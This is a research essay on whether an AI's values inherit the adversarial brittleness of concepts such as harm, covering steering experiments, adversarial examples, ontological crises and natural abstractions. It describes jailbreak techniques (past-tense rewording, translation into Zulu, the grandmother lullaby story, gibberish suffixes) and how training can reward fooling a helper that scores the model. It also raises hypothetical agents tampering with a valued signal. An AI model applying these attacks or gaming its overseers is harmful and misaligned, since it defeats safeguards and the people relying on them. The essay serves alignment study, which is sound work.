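# Whether an AI's values inherit the adversarial brittleness of the concepts they refer to

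## The argument that a goal is only as robust as its concepts

Many of the goals developers have in mind for AI systems concern morally loaded things such as harm or honesty, and a system can act on such a goal only if something inside it detects when harm or dishonesty is present. For example, a user might ask an assistant that is meant to avoid harm to write an advertisement for a household cleaner that combines bleach with ammonia. Nothing in the wording sounds dangerous, but the mixture gives off a toxic gas. If the assistant doesn't make that connection, it will write the advertisement, however thoroughly its developers trained it to refuse harmful requests.

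Researchers have known for more than a decade that the concepts neural networks learn can fail badly on inputs chosen to make them fail. According to the inheritance argument, a goal is at most as robust as the internal representation of the concept it refers to, so if an assistant's concept of harm fails on such inputs, its goal of avoiding harm fails on them too.

### Concepts inside a network

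A world model is the part of a system that represents and predicts its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give the term an exact sense: an estimate, with bounded error, of the probability that the environment moves from one state to another when the agent takes a given action. They proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned such a model, and they showed how to extract it by offering the agent either-or choices between goals and recording which it pursues. Suppose the agent succeeds at least $(1-\delta)$ times as often as the best possible agent, on all goals of up to $n$ sub-goals. Then the extracted estimate $\hat{P}$ of a true probability $P$ satisfies

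$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the agent's model is guaranteed to estimate an event of probability 0.5 to within 0.1. For an event of probability 0.01, the error can be about 0.02, so the model may assign the event a probability of zero. A competent agent must therefore learn how its environment usually works, but it can remain ignorant of unusual situations, which is where an adversary would search. The theorem also assumes a finite environment that the agent observes in full, and it doesn't imply that the model contains a concept of harm.

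Any world model in a neural network consists of activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from an input and passes on. Much current work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write a layer's activations as $h(x) \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\,v_j$, where $v_j$ is the direction for concept $j$ and $a_j(x)$ is how strongly the input $x$ activates it. If two inputs differ only in concept $j$, their activations should then differ by a multiple of $v_j$.

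In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a direction of this kind for harm in three open chat models, all small by current standards. They recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each user instruction, averaged them separately for harmful and harmless instructions, and subtracted one average from the other.

Researchers use concept directions for probing and steering. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a concept; a linear probe measures how far the activations extend along a direction and compares the result with a threshold. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes steering as intervening on the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights, and observing how its behaviour changes. When Zhao and colleagues added the harm direction to harmless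 instructions, one model refused up to 94% of them, though the rates were much lower in the other two. The direction might simply trigger the words of a refusal without representing harm, so they also appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. Steering along the harm direction moved the answers for innocuous requests, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", from "No" towards "Certainly".

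A model does not necessarily use a direction that detects a concept, though. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that ordinary probes pick up predictive patterns along directions that have little effect on later layers. Restricting the probes to directions with a large downstream effect improved steering by a median of 118% in the Gemma models and 17% in the Llama models, and largely preserved detection. Conversely, in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), two training methods learned directions that steered well but detected concepts only slightly better than random directions did. The inheritance argument concerns how the model's own later layers read out a concept, so the failure of an outside probe is evidence about that readout only to the extent that the probe and the later layers depend on the same thing.

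### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, so that a classifier's output changes although the true answer does not. In the usual notation, the attacker has a classifier $f$ and a correctly classified input $x$, and looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \ne f(x), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ caps the size of the change. For small colour images a common cap is 8/255 of the full brightness range at each pixel value, too little for most people to notice.

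The attacker finds $\delta$ with the same tool that trained the network. As Zack M. Davis explains in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), training computes how the error changes with each network parameter and adjusts the parameters to reduce it, while an attack computes how the error changes with each pixel and adjusts the pixels to increase it.

The formula leaves out the clause about the true answer, and Davis points out that no program can check that clause. A person has to confirm that the altered picture still shows a bird. For photographs, researchers avoid this check by assuming that a small enough change never alters the true class. No comparable rule exists for harm, because changing one word can make a safe recipe poisonous, while a complete rewrite can leave the intent unchanged. A commenter on the same essay made a related objection to adversarial training, the standard defence,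 in which developers retrain a network on attacks against it. This training requires a list of the changes an attacker may make and correct labels for the results, and it is unclear where either would come from if the attacker is a powerful system searching over everything it could do to the world.

### The argument in four steps

1. The goal acts through an internal concept, and touches the world only by way of that concept.
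2. The concept's readout can come apart from what the concept stands for.
3. Some process searches for inputs or plans on which the two come apart.
4. On those inputs or plans, the goal fails.

Even a crude goal has the structure that the opening step describes. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses the familiar example of a machine that maximises the number of paperclips. Its utility function counts paperclips, so its world model has to contain them. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that human values cannot attach to observations instead. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from two possible worlds, and in one of them a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. The person would probably see no difference and rank the worlds equally, even though they prefer the world without the genocide. People value hidden variables that an observer has to infer, and an AI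 that shares such a value needs a pointer, which is whatever connects its goal to its own version of the inferred variable.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* describes how a rule about as complex as "if you see bright light, close your eyes" can produce very elaborate behaviour when its trigger is an abstract concept rather than a raw sensation. The essay treats this as good news, because developers who could read a world model could also choose what the system aims at. It does not dwell on the drawback that a simple rule cannot by itself detect when the concept has misfired. Steering experiments provide the most direct evidence on this step of the argument, since they change the concept while leaving the outside world as it was. The results of Zhao and colleagues support this step for refusal in chat models, which is a narrow sort of goal.

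As for the readout, the linear picture already shows how it can go wrong. If the directions have unit length, the readout of concept $j$ is

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference, spurious signal from other concepts whose directions overlap with $v_j$. On natural inputs, few concepts are active together, so the sum stays small, but Stevinson and colleagues note that an attacker can craft inputs that activate combinations of concepts that never occur in natural data.

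In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how large the gap can be for image classes. They repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a standard classifier assigned the image to a class such as "cat" with more than 90% confidence, then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. The space of images had 3,072 dimensions, and the images the classifier labelled as cats varied along about 3,060 of them, whereas real photographs of a single class vary along ten or twenty. This classifier labelled about 95% of ordinary test images correctly, but none correctly under adversarial attack. Starting from noise may inflate the count, since noise already varies in every direction, but the images it confidently labelled as cats did include some that look like static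 to a person.

People have long disagreed about whether better training would close such gaps. In a 2018 exchange that Davis reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, predicted that gradient descent would go on leaving "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned, which a powerful intelligence could find. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that adversarial training would probably work given enough model capacity and data. Davis leaned tentatively towards Christiano because, in experiments, attacks on hardened image classifiers also changed what people saw. Newer measurements weigh against Christiano's view for now. Salvatore and colleagues found that, across 18 networks, robustness rose as the dimension of the machine's concept fell, but even the most robust networks remained far from the human figure.

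The evidence above concerns pictures of cats and trucks. For value concepts, the relevant evidence comes from toy networks in which researchers control how much concepts overlap, and from tests of probes for truth, harm and deception. A concept can also fail without an adversary, either because an input is unfamiliar or because the world model around the concept changes and it loses its meaning.

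The argument depends most on its step about search, because without a search the system would rarely encounter a rare error. Suppose a harm concept wrongly classifies one plan in a million as harmless. A user with everyday requests will probably never encounter the error. A planner that compares ten million plans will encounter about ten, and if the error also makes those plans score higher than the ones that really are harmless, the planner will choose one of them. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such errors. Davis describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which a network learned to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. It made no errors on ten million samples, but most axes of its decision boundary were in the wrong place, so it assigned some points on one sphere to the other.

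The searcher can be a user trying to get round an assistant's refusals, or the training process. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR AI considers training schemes in which a helper system scores or checks the main one. Training that rewards the main system for high scores also rewards it for fooling the helper. FAR AI rates the risk of exploitation, subjectively by its own account, as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and low to medium for imitation learning. The searcher could also be the agent's own planner, though researchers disagree about whether a sensible agent would ever search for flaws in its own values. Experiments that directly maximise a learned concept are relevant to this step, as are matches in which opponents trained to find the mistakes of superhuman Go programs defeated them.

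### A strong reading and a weak one

The conclusion that the goal fails can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, brittle concepts make brittle goals, so showing that a system's concept of harm breaks under search also shows that its goal of avoiding harm does. On the weak reading, a goal can be no more robust than its concepts, but it may be much less robust. Davis has the weak reading in mind when he calls having a concept of the right thing necessary, if not sufficient, for doing the right thing.

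A little arithmetic separates them. Let $c$ be the share of inputs on which the concept's readout is correct, $l$ the chance that the system acts well when the readout is correct, and $r$ the chance that it acts well anyway when the readout is wrong. The share of inputs on which the system acts well is

$$c\,l + (1-c)\,r$$

On the weak reading, $r$ is close to zero, so the total cannot exceed $c$. The strong reading adds that a search will drive both $c$ and the total towards zero on the inputs it selects. Opponents of the strong reading can deny that such a search takes place, or argue that some concepts hold up under it. The natural abstraction hypothesis, that very different learners converge on the same high-level concepts, offers some hope that such concepts exist.

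There is evidence that $l$ is less than one. Zhao and colleagues scored each instruction by how close its activations were to the average for harmful instructions compared with the average for harmless ones. Many harmful instructions that a model accepted still scored as harmful. In those cases the model represented the instruction as harmful but did not refuse it, so improving its concept of harm would not help.

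The same experiments give reason to doubt the upper limit. The models also refused some harmless instructions that their internal scores correctly classified as harmless, so something other than the harm concept triggered the refusal, perhaps a superficial feature of the wording. This second route to refusal caused mistakes here, but such a route could also produce a correct refusal when the concept fails, as could a separate filter outside the model. The limit therefore holds strictly only when the concept is the sole route from harm to refusal, which does not seem to be true of these chat models.

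### What a system pursues and what it can do

A faulty concept inside a goal is harder to correct than an ordinary failure of competence. If a classifier mistakes static for a cat, engineers can hope that a more capable one will do better. When a system's factual beliefs are wrong, its predictions fail and it can learn from the errors, but if its concept of harm is wrong, it judges the outcomes of its actions by that same concept and sees no error. Added capability can then make the problem worse, because a stronger planner more reliably reaches the cases where the concept is wrong.

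Jailbreaks, prompts that get an assistant to do what its developers trained it to refuse, show how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of failure apart. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an essay from February 2026, treats jailbreaks as failures of goals. It argues that language models can recognise that a request for a nerve-agent recipe is harmful, yet some have still complied when the user put the request in the past tense or translated it into Zulu. In reply, one commenter described an older trick in which a user claims that a late grandmother used to sing the recipe for napalm as a lullaby. If the story were true, repeating the recipe would do little further harm, so on this view the assistant is gullible but its values are intact. Another commenter answered that many jailbreaks are strings of gibberish, which can hardly work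 by convincing the assistant of something false.

Measurements inside the models suggest that both sides describe real cases. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording sometimes turned the internal harm score negative, so that the request registered as harmless. Gibberish suffixes and adversarial templates generally suppressed the refusal signal instead, in some cases while the harm score stayed high. The inheritance argument describes the persuasion cases well, because the goal failed when the concept did. When a suffix or template left the harm score high, a perfect concept of harm would not have stopped the attack.

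## Three ways a value concept can fail: hostile search, unfamiliar inputs and a changed world model

People found the jailbreaks described above by looking for them, but a concept of harm can also fail when nobody is trying to break it. A hospital's planning assistant might receive a kind of request that its training never covered. Medicine might also change until a notion like death, which much of the assistant's concept of harm depends on, no longer has a single meaning. These failures have different causes, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with the others.

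### Definitions

Let $x$ be a plan, let $c(x)$ be 1 if the plan is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let $\hat c(x)$ be the system's readout of $c(x)$. Suppose the readout does well on $D$, the distribution of plans that developers used for training and testing.

Distributional brittleness is a high average error under a new distribution $D'$ that nobody chose in order to cause failure:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D'}[\hat c(x)\ne c(x)] \;\gg\; \Pr_{x\sim D}[\hat c(x)\ne c(x)]$$

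For example, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) report in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that image recognition systems trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, lose 40–45% of their accuracy on ObjectNet, whose photographs show household objects from unusual angles.

Adversarial brittleness concerns the worst input that a search can reach. If $S$ is the set of plans within reach, the concept is brittle in this sense when

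$$\max_{x\in S}\,|\hat c(x)-c(x)| = 1$$

A single misjudged plan in $S$ is enough, however rare such plans are, so the contents of $S$ matter a great deal. In an attack on an image classifier, $S$ may contain only tiny changes to one photograph, whereas for a planner it contains every plan the planner can generate.

Both definitions assume that $c(x)$ exists, but in ontological brittleness $c$ itself fails. An ontology, in this literature, is the set of states that a world model can represent. Suppose $c$ is defined for every state in an old ontology $O_0$, and the system adopts a new ontology $O_1$. Applying $c$ to a state in $O_1$ requires first translating that state into $O_0$ with a map $\phi: O_1 \to O_0$, so the new concept is $c\circ\phi$. The concept is brittle if no translation exists, or if several reasonable translations give different values. Where these values differ, $c$ has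 no settled value, so the readout is neither right nor wrong.

### One flawed plan in 10,000

Suppose a harm readout wrongly approves 1 plan in 10,000. If the errors are independent and each plan has the same chance $p$ of being wrongly approved, the chance of at least one wrong approval among $n$ plans is $1-(1-p)^n$. This is a special case of aggregate risk, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* as $1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the $i$-th query to a language model produces some undesired behaviour.

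| Situation | Error rate | Plans considered | Chance of at least one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | about 0.1% |
| Unfamiliar requests | 2% | 10 | about 18% |
| A search | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 63% |

Unfamiliar requests raise the error rate, whereas both search and heavy use raise the number of plans. Jones and colleagues treat heavy use as a danger in its own right because developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then deploy it to answer billions. From 900 queries, they forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. They assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers.

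A planner that searches many plans can be much more likely to carry out a flawed one than a user who carries out a single plan. If each plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed and 10,000 users each carry out one, there is a 63% chance that at least one user gets a flawed plan, but each user's own risk is still 1 in 10,000. A planner that compares 10,000 plans carries out only the one with the highest score. Its chance of carrying out a flawed plan is 63% if flawed plans score highest, but stays at 1 in 10,000 if flaws are unrelated to scores. The first assumption is often more realistic, because a plan that skips a safety check may well be quicker and cheaper than one that includes it. How fast the error in the chosen plan grows as the planner compares more plans depends on the details.

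A stricter test of the concept might seem to solve this. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show how strict it would have to be. In their simplest model, the world has a finite set $X$ of possible states, and people score each from 0 to 1. Developers train an agent until its scores differ from the human ones on at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states, and then let it optimise. An agent's scores are catastrophic if, as its optimising power grows, the expected human score always falls to the lowest available. Provided that people do not score every state the same and call no state perfect, catastrophic scores can pass the test exactly when

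$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}$$

A single disagreement can make an agent choose the worst state, if the agent gives that state the top score. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches. People give 0.9 to the setting that lets both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the settings that divert one of them, and 0 to the setting that diverts both, because the trains then crash. An agent that agrees on the other three settings but gives the crash 1.0 will choose the crash. With twenty switches there are about a million settings, so the same fault would produce an error rate of only about one in a million. When they model the world as continuous instead, catastrophic scores can pass the test however strict it is.

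These theorems prove that such an agent can pass, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Failure is also harder in the finite model when people regard many states as perfect, because the agent then fails only if it undervalues all of them and overvalues a disaster.

An AI's goal can also be weaker than the concept it refers to. A planner scores the result it predicts for each plan, so even with a flawless concept of harm, it can choose a harmful plan because its prediction is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if, under the same reward function, it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another but the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that if the agent may choose any policy, including policies that change over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly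 or rates them all equal. Such reversals can occur even when the model's predictions are good on average.

### When the world model changes

Suppose the hospital assistant learned about harm from old records, in which a patient's heart and brain always stopped within minutes of each other, so its world model needed only one state for "dead". A ventilator can now supply enough oxygen to keep the heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working. The old concept does not determine whether removing such a patient's organs for transplant harms the patient.

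Suppose 300 of the 10,000 plans concern patients like this, and the readout approves all 300 and still makes its one original mistake. Its error rate is 0.01% if death means the permanent loss of brain function and 3.01% if death means the end of the heartbeat, and testing the readout can't establish which figure is correct.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, named the problem. An agent undergoes an ontological crisis when it replaces its model of the world and its goal has no definite meaning in the new one. His example is an agent schooled in classical physics that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as a matter of how atoms move. In a quantum model atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not mention them at all. A designer could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of sensor readings,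 which every model has to predict. Like Wentworth, de Blanc rejects goals of that kind, and he warns that an agent that values a signal may tamper with it.

He proposed instead to compute the translation $\phi$ from the structure of the two models. He looked for a map from new states to old ones and a second map back, so that each model could simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, for instance, one should be able to translate the current state into the old model, predict the effect there and translate the result back. The two models should also make the same predictions about what the agent will sense. Any utility function $U$ on the old states then becomes $U\circ\phi$ on the new ones.

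De Blanc tried this method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then learns that there are five cells. The program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and the new middle cell about half to each of the old inner cells, so the translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. This goal was easy to translate because the agent could see when it was at an end, while the inner cells all looked alike. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would have given the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, a compromise that nobody chose. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. Later work has continued in this direction; for example, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*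 (2025) formally defines a linear translation.

Defining a concept precisely does not prevent the problem. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent built to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. Its programmers know nothing of nuclear physics, and they let it consider only universes in which atoms are fundamental. When experiments reveal quantum effects, the simplest explanation available to the agent is that it lives in an atomic universe containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics. It will then try to make diamond in that outer universe, and no one can predict what this would lead it to do in ours.

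A person in the same position would simply decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it. Physics alone does not determine the result. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines carbon as six protons and any number of neutrons, so carbon-14 counts, but the old concept did not require that answer. Chimpanzees raise the same difficulty for the concept of a person. Anyone who restates "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities has to decide whether a smaller frontal cortex and empathy without recursive language are enough. A better world model can describe the chimpanzee's brain more accurately without settling that question.

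New physics may be a long way off, but Arbital predicts that the problem will arise much earlier, as soon as a system discovers a more efficient way to represent diamonds. The number of concepts affected is uncertain. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes coming to believe in one new thing, such as a particular dog, from gaining or losing a whole category. It predicts that theoretical concepts will be replaced repeatedly but that everyday categories will last, because even a very advanced system may have no better way to identify dogs than by the features people use. Value concepts probably lie somewhere in between. Most harms are everyday events, and a broken leg will still be a broken leg whatever biology discovers, but the boundaries of death and personhood depend on theory.

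Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, has tried to deal with unfamiliar inputs and changed ontologies together. He calls it model splintering when the features behind a goal stop occurring together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines the remedy, concept extrapolation, as the ability to extend a concept safely from a narrow training context to a more general one. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong puts all such changes on a continuum, from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes of ontology so extreme that it is unclear what to do. A concept may have one clear successor, as energy did after relativity, or several, as when the old idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the sensation of warmth.

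The continuum is a fair description of how concepts change, but it has an important threshold. People know the right answer in cases before the threshold, so only the system can be wrong there, but in cases beyond it they have to choose an answer before anyone can say whether the system is wrong.

### Robustness of one kind without another

A concept can be reliable on average and still fail under search, as the readout with one flaw in 10,000 does. The image classifier that Salvatore and colleagues measured is a real example.

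In principle, robustness to attack can also protect a system from unfamiliar inputs, because the average error cannot exceed the worst error on the same inputs. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that an image classifier's robustness to an attack is a lower bound on its robustness to every change the attacker was allowed to make. However, those changes usually don't include natural ones such as a new camera angle. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found little correlation in practice between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural changes. Classifiers that resisted attacks better generally did no better on naturally different datasets than their ordinary accuracy would predict.

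Training against attacks can even make a model worse at handling unfamiliar inputs. Moayeri and colleagues studied a linear model with two sorts of feature: core features, which determine the answer, and spurious ones, which merely correlate with it. They showed that under an attack of size $\epsilon$ the expected loss of a model with weights $\theta$ is

$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

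Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary squared error, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $\|\theta\|_q$ measures the size of the weights in a way that depends on the type of attack. Training against the attack therefore favours models with small weights. In an extreme case, a spurious feature is an exact copy of a core one, and a model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature makes the same predictions as one that puts ½ on each. If the attack is limited by the straight-line length of the change, the size of the weights is 1 for the first model and about 0.71 for the second, so training will spread the weight. The spurious feature then contributes half of each prediction, and the model fails when the correlation breaks. If the attacker may instead change every feature by up to $\epsilon$, the relevant size is the sum of the weights, which is 1 for both models, so spreading the weight has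 no benefit unless the spurious feature has a larger scale.

Their experiments supported this analysis. Across five benchmarks, twenty adversarially trained image classifiers relied on backgrounds more than conventionally trained ones did, especially when the training attacks limited the Euclidean (straight-line) size of the change to the image.

Ontological brittleness is independent of the other two failures. A diamond detector could be correct about every arrangement of atoms that its model can represent, so that neither a search nor a strange crystal would fool it, and still have no answer for carbon-14. Conversely, classifiers mistake static for a cat and fail to recognise a chair photographed from above, even though everyone agrees on the right answers. The problems can also compound. If the hospital assistant scores plans by the number of transplants they make possible, its search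 will favour the 300 plans for which its concept of harm gives no settled answer.

### What each remedy can do

Broader training data is the natural remedy for unfamiliar inputs. If developers collect enough examples of the new requests to reduce the error rate from 2% to 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one error in ten such requests falls from 18% to 0.1%. The search over 10,000 plans still has a 63% chance of finding an error.

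To reduce that 63% to 1%, developers would have to cut the error rate a hundredfold, to about one in a million. Even checking that they had succeeded would take around three million random plans without a single error, for 95% confidence, and a search over a million plans would bring the chance back to 63%. Worst-case training is more direct. Developers choose the readout's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the loss $L$ on the worst variant of each training example,

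$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L\big(\hat c_\theta(x'),\,c(x')\big)\right]$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of permitted variants of $x$. This targets the flaws that a search would find, though only within $S(x)$, and after a change of ontology some of the correct answers $c(x')$ that it needs do not exist.

Designers can also weaken the search. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of plans instead of taking the best one. If 1 plan in 10,000 is flawed and $q$ is 1%, then at most 1% of the top plans can be flawed, even if every flawed plan scores near the top. However, the agent usually won't pick the best plan.

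When an AI's world model changes, developers need a rule for carrying the concept over to the new model, and there is little evidence for such rules. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested one in a simple platform game. In training, the coin that earned the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" were the same goal. In testing, the coin appeared in random places. A conventionally trained agent got it in 59.13% of levels, little better than the 55.50% for a script that only moved right. The paper's algorithm compared unrewarded images from the new levels with images from training and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to the coin and the right-hand end. An agent that maximised the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels. When a person looked at one image for each candidate and picked the correct goal,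 the figure rose to 71.70%.

The result is encouraging, but the algorithm is proprietary, and the last agent, unlike the conventional one, had extra training in the new levels. The test is also at the easy end of Armstrong's continuum, because the designers wanted the coin and the person who chose between the images already knew that.

Armstrong suggested in the AXRP interview that when nobody knows the answer, a system could combine the candidates conservatively, for example by adding up their logarithms, so that a plan has to do reasonably well on all of them. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that some candidates are exact opposites. One might reward a high bank balance forever, while another rewards a high balance only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Past that length, no plan satisfies both. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore such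 reversals unless there is evidence for them, and he described conservative combination as a placeholder for a full method. The organ transplants are a harder case because there are serious arguments for both definitions of death. A cautious rule would reject all 300 plans, and patients waiting for those organs would die.

The system could ask its programmers instead. Arbital points out that the same problem may arise there, because "programmer" is also a concept in the old model. An agent that defined programmers as things made of carbon atoms might be unable to find any once its new model describes the universe as quantum fields.

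Even a perfect translation would preserve the old mistakes. If the readout wrongly approves a state $s$ in the old model, the translated readout $\hat c\circ\phi$ wrongly approves every new state that $\phi$ maps to $s$. A finer model may divide $s$ into thousands of states, which gives a search more ways to reach the same error.

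## What the natural abstraction hypothesis does and does not promise

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, good world models contain largely the same concepts, because the world's structure favours certain concepts regardless of who or what is learning. If so, developers would have much less need for a rule for translating a concept from one model to the next. If harm is one of the favoured concepts, an AI trained only to predict its surroundings would learn roughly the same concept of harm that people have, and might keep it as its understanding of physics improved.

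The natural abstraction hypothesis is about which concepts learners acquire. The inheritance argument depends on how robust those concepts are to adversarial search, and all learners could acquire the same concept without it being robust.

### Information that matters far away

John Wentworth, who has done most to develop the hypothesis, explains it with trees in his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*. Someone standing across a field from an oak can see its height and the shape of its crown. The exact positions of the molecules in its bark also affect the light and air around it, but the random motion of the air wipes out every usable trace of them before any reaches the observer. Wentworth defines a natural abstraction as a concept that summarises all the information about a thing that is relevant to anything far away, and that doesn't depend much on what counts as far away.

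A learner with unlimited computing power could simulate every molecule and would not need summaries. Real learners can't handle that much information, so they do better with a compact variable that keeps what helps predict distant things. Wentworth points to neural networks with different architectures and training data in which a single neuron, or one direction in activation space, responds to trees.

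One commenter on the essay wrote that nobody seems to find the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part" in a brain or a network, although it is easy to define. The commenter thought this was partly because brains and networks share a built-in preference for patterns that recur and stay together in space and time. Wentworth expects the data to outweigh such preferences for a very wide range of learners. But if the commenter is right, a learner with different built-in preferences could settle on different concepts.

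### From predicting people to valuing what they value

*Alignment By Default* applies this idea to values in two stages. The first is training for prediction. A simulation of some people that was accurate down to the molecule would contain all the information about their values, just as a simulated forest contains its trees, but picking out the values would also require an embedding, which specifies where in the model they are. Networks evidently learn simple embeddings of trees, even though trees are complicated products of evolution, so the complexity of human values does not by itself rule out a simple embedding. Wentworth reasons that "human" is a natural abstraction and that values are part of the summary of a human, much as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree. He estimated a chance of about 70% that predictive training gives a broad class of systems a simple embedding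 of human values.

In the second stage, developers train the system on data about what people want, but any such data are only a proxy. If human raters supply them, the system can do well by learning what people value, but even better by learning what makes raters approve. Wentworth hopes the data will be good enough to lead the system to its existing model of human values, yet too noisy for it to work out how the developers collected them. He concedes that no such middle range may exist. Given a simple embedding, he put the chance of success at 10–20%. Multiplying by the 70% chance of a simple embedding gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He roughly halved that estimate for the long term, when the first aligned system would have to help align its successors.

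A reader objected that a system good at predicting people would also have concepts of what various groups say about values, and that these would match the training data better than the values themselves. Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected the route to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. The system's concept of human values could then be flawless, but its goal would refer to something else.

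Wentworth later added a distinction that he thought almost every reader had missed. He is fairly confident that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions: people care about things like trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields. He is much less confident that "human values" themselves are a natural abstraction, because cultures differ far more in their values than in their ideas of what a tree is. He has since said that his 70% estimate referred to the inputs, and has raised it to at least 85%.

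The distinction matters for harm and honesty because each involves both sides of it. A broken leg, a person's beliefs and the sentences they say are all inputs in Wentworth's sense. Whether a painful but useful operation counts as harm, or a white lie as dishonest, is closer to the part that varies. A system could also learn how people use the words "harm" and "human values" from text alone, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The commenter who gave the head-or-thumb example thought this everyday usage was too contradictory to be worth maximising, and expected an AI that maximised it to produce a lot of showy virtue and little improvement in the world.

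### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replaced the informal idea of distance with two exact conditions. A latent variable is something that a model does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be observations of two parts of the world, and let $\Lambda$ be a latent variable. The first condition, mediation, requires the observations to be independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

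$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

The second, redundancy, requires each observation to determine $\Lambda$ by itself:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

Here $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after seeing $X_1$. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

Suppose a wood contains equal numbers of oaks and birches, and a walker picks one leaf from the north side of a tree and one from its south side. Either leaf alone shows the species, so the species meets the redundancy condition. Each leaf also has a one-in-two chance of insect holes, independently of the other. Once the walker knows the species, one leaf therefore gives no further information about the other, so the species also meets the mediation condition and is a natural latent. The number of holes in the north leaf is not a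 natural latent, because the south leaf does not determine it. The standard example from physics is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which any small region of the gas reveals almost exactly.

The theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation, but their models can otherwise be entirely different. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be certain her latent $\Lambda^A$ is a function of Bob's latent $\Lambda^B$, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural.

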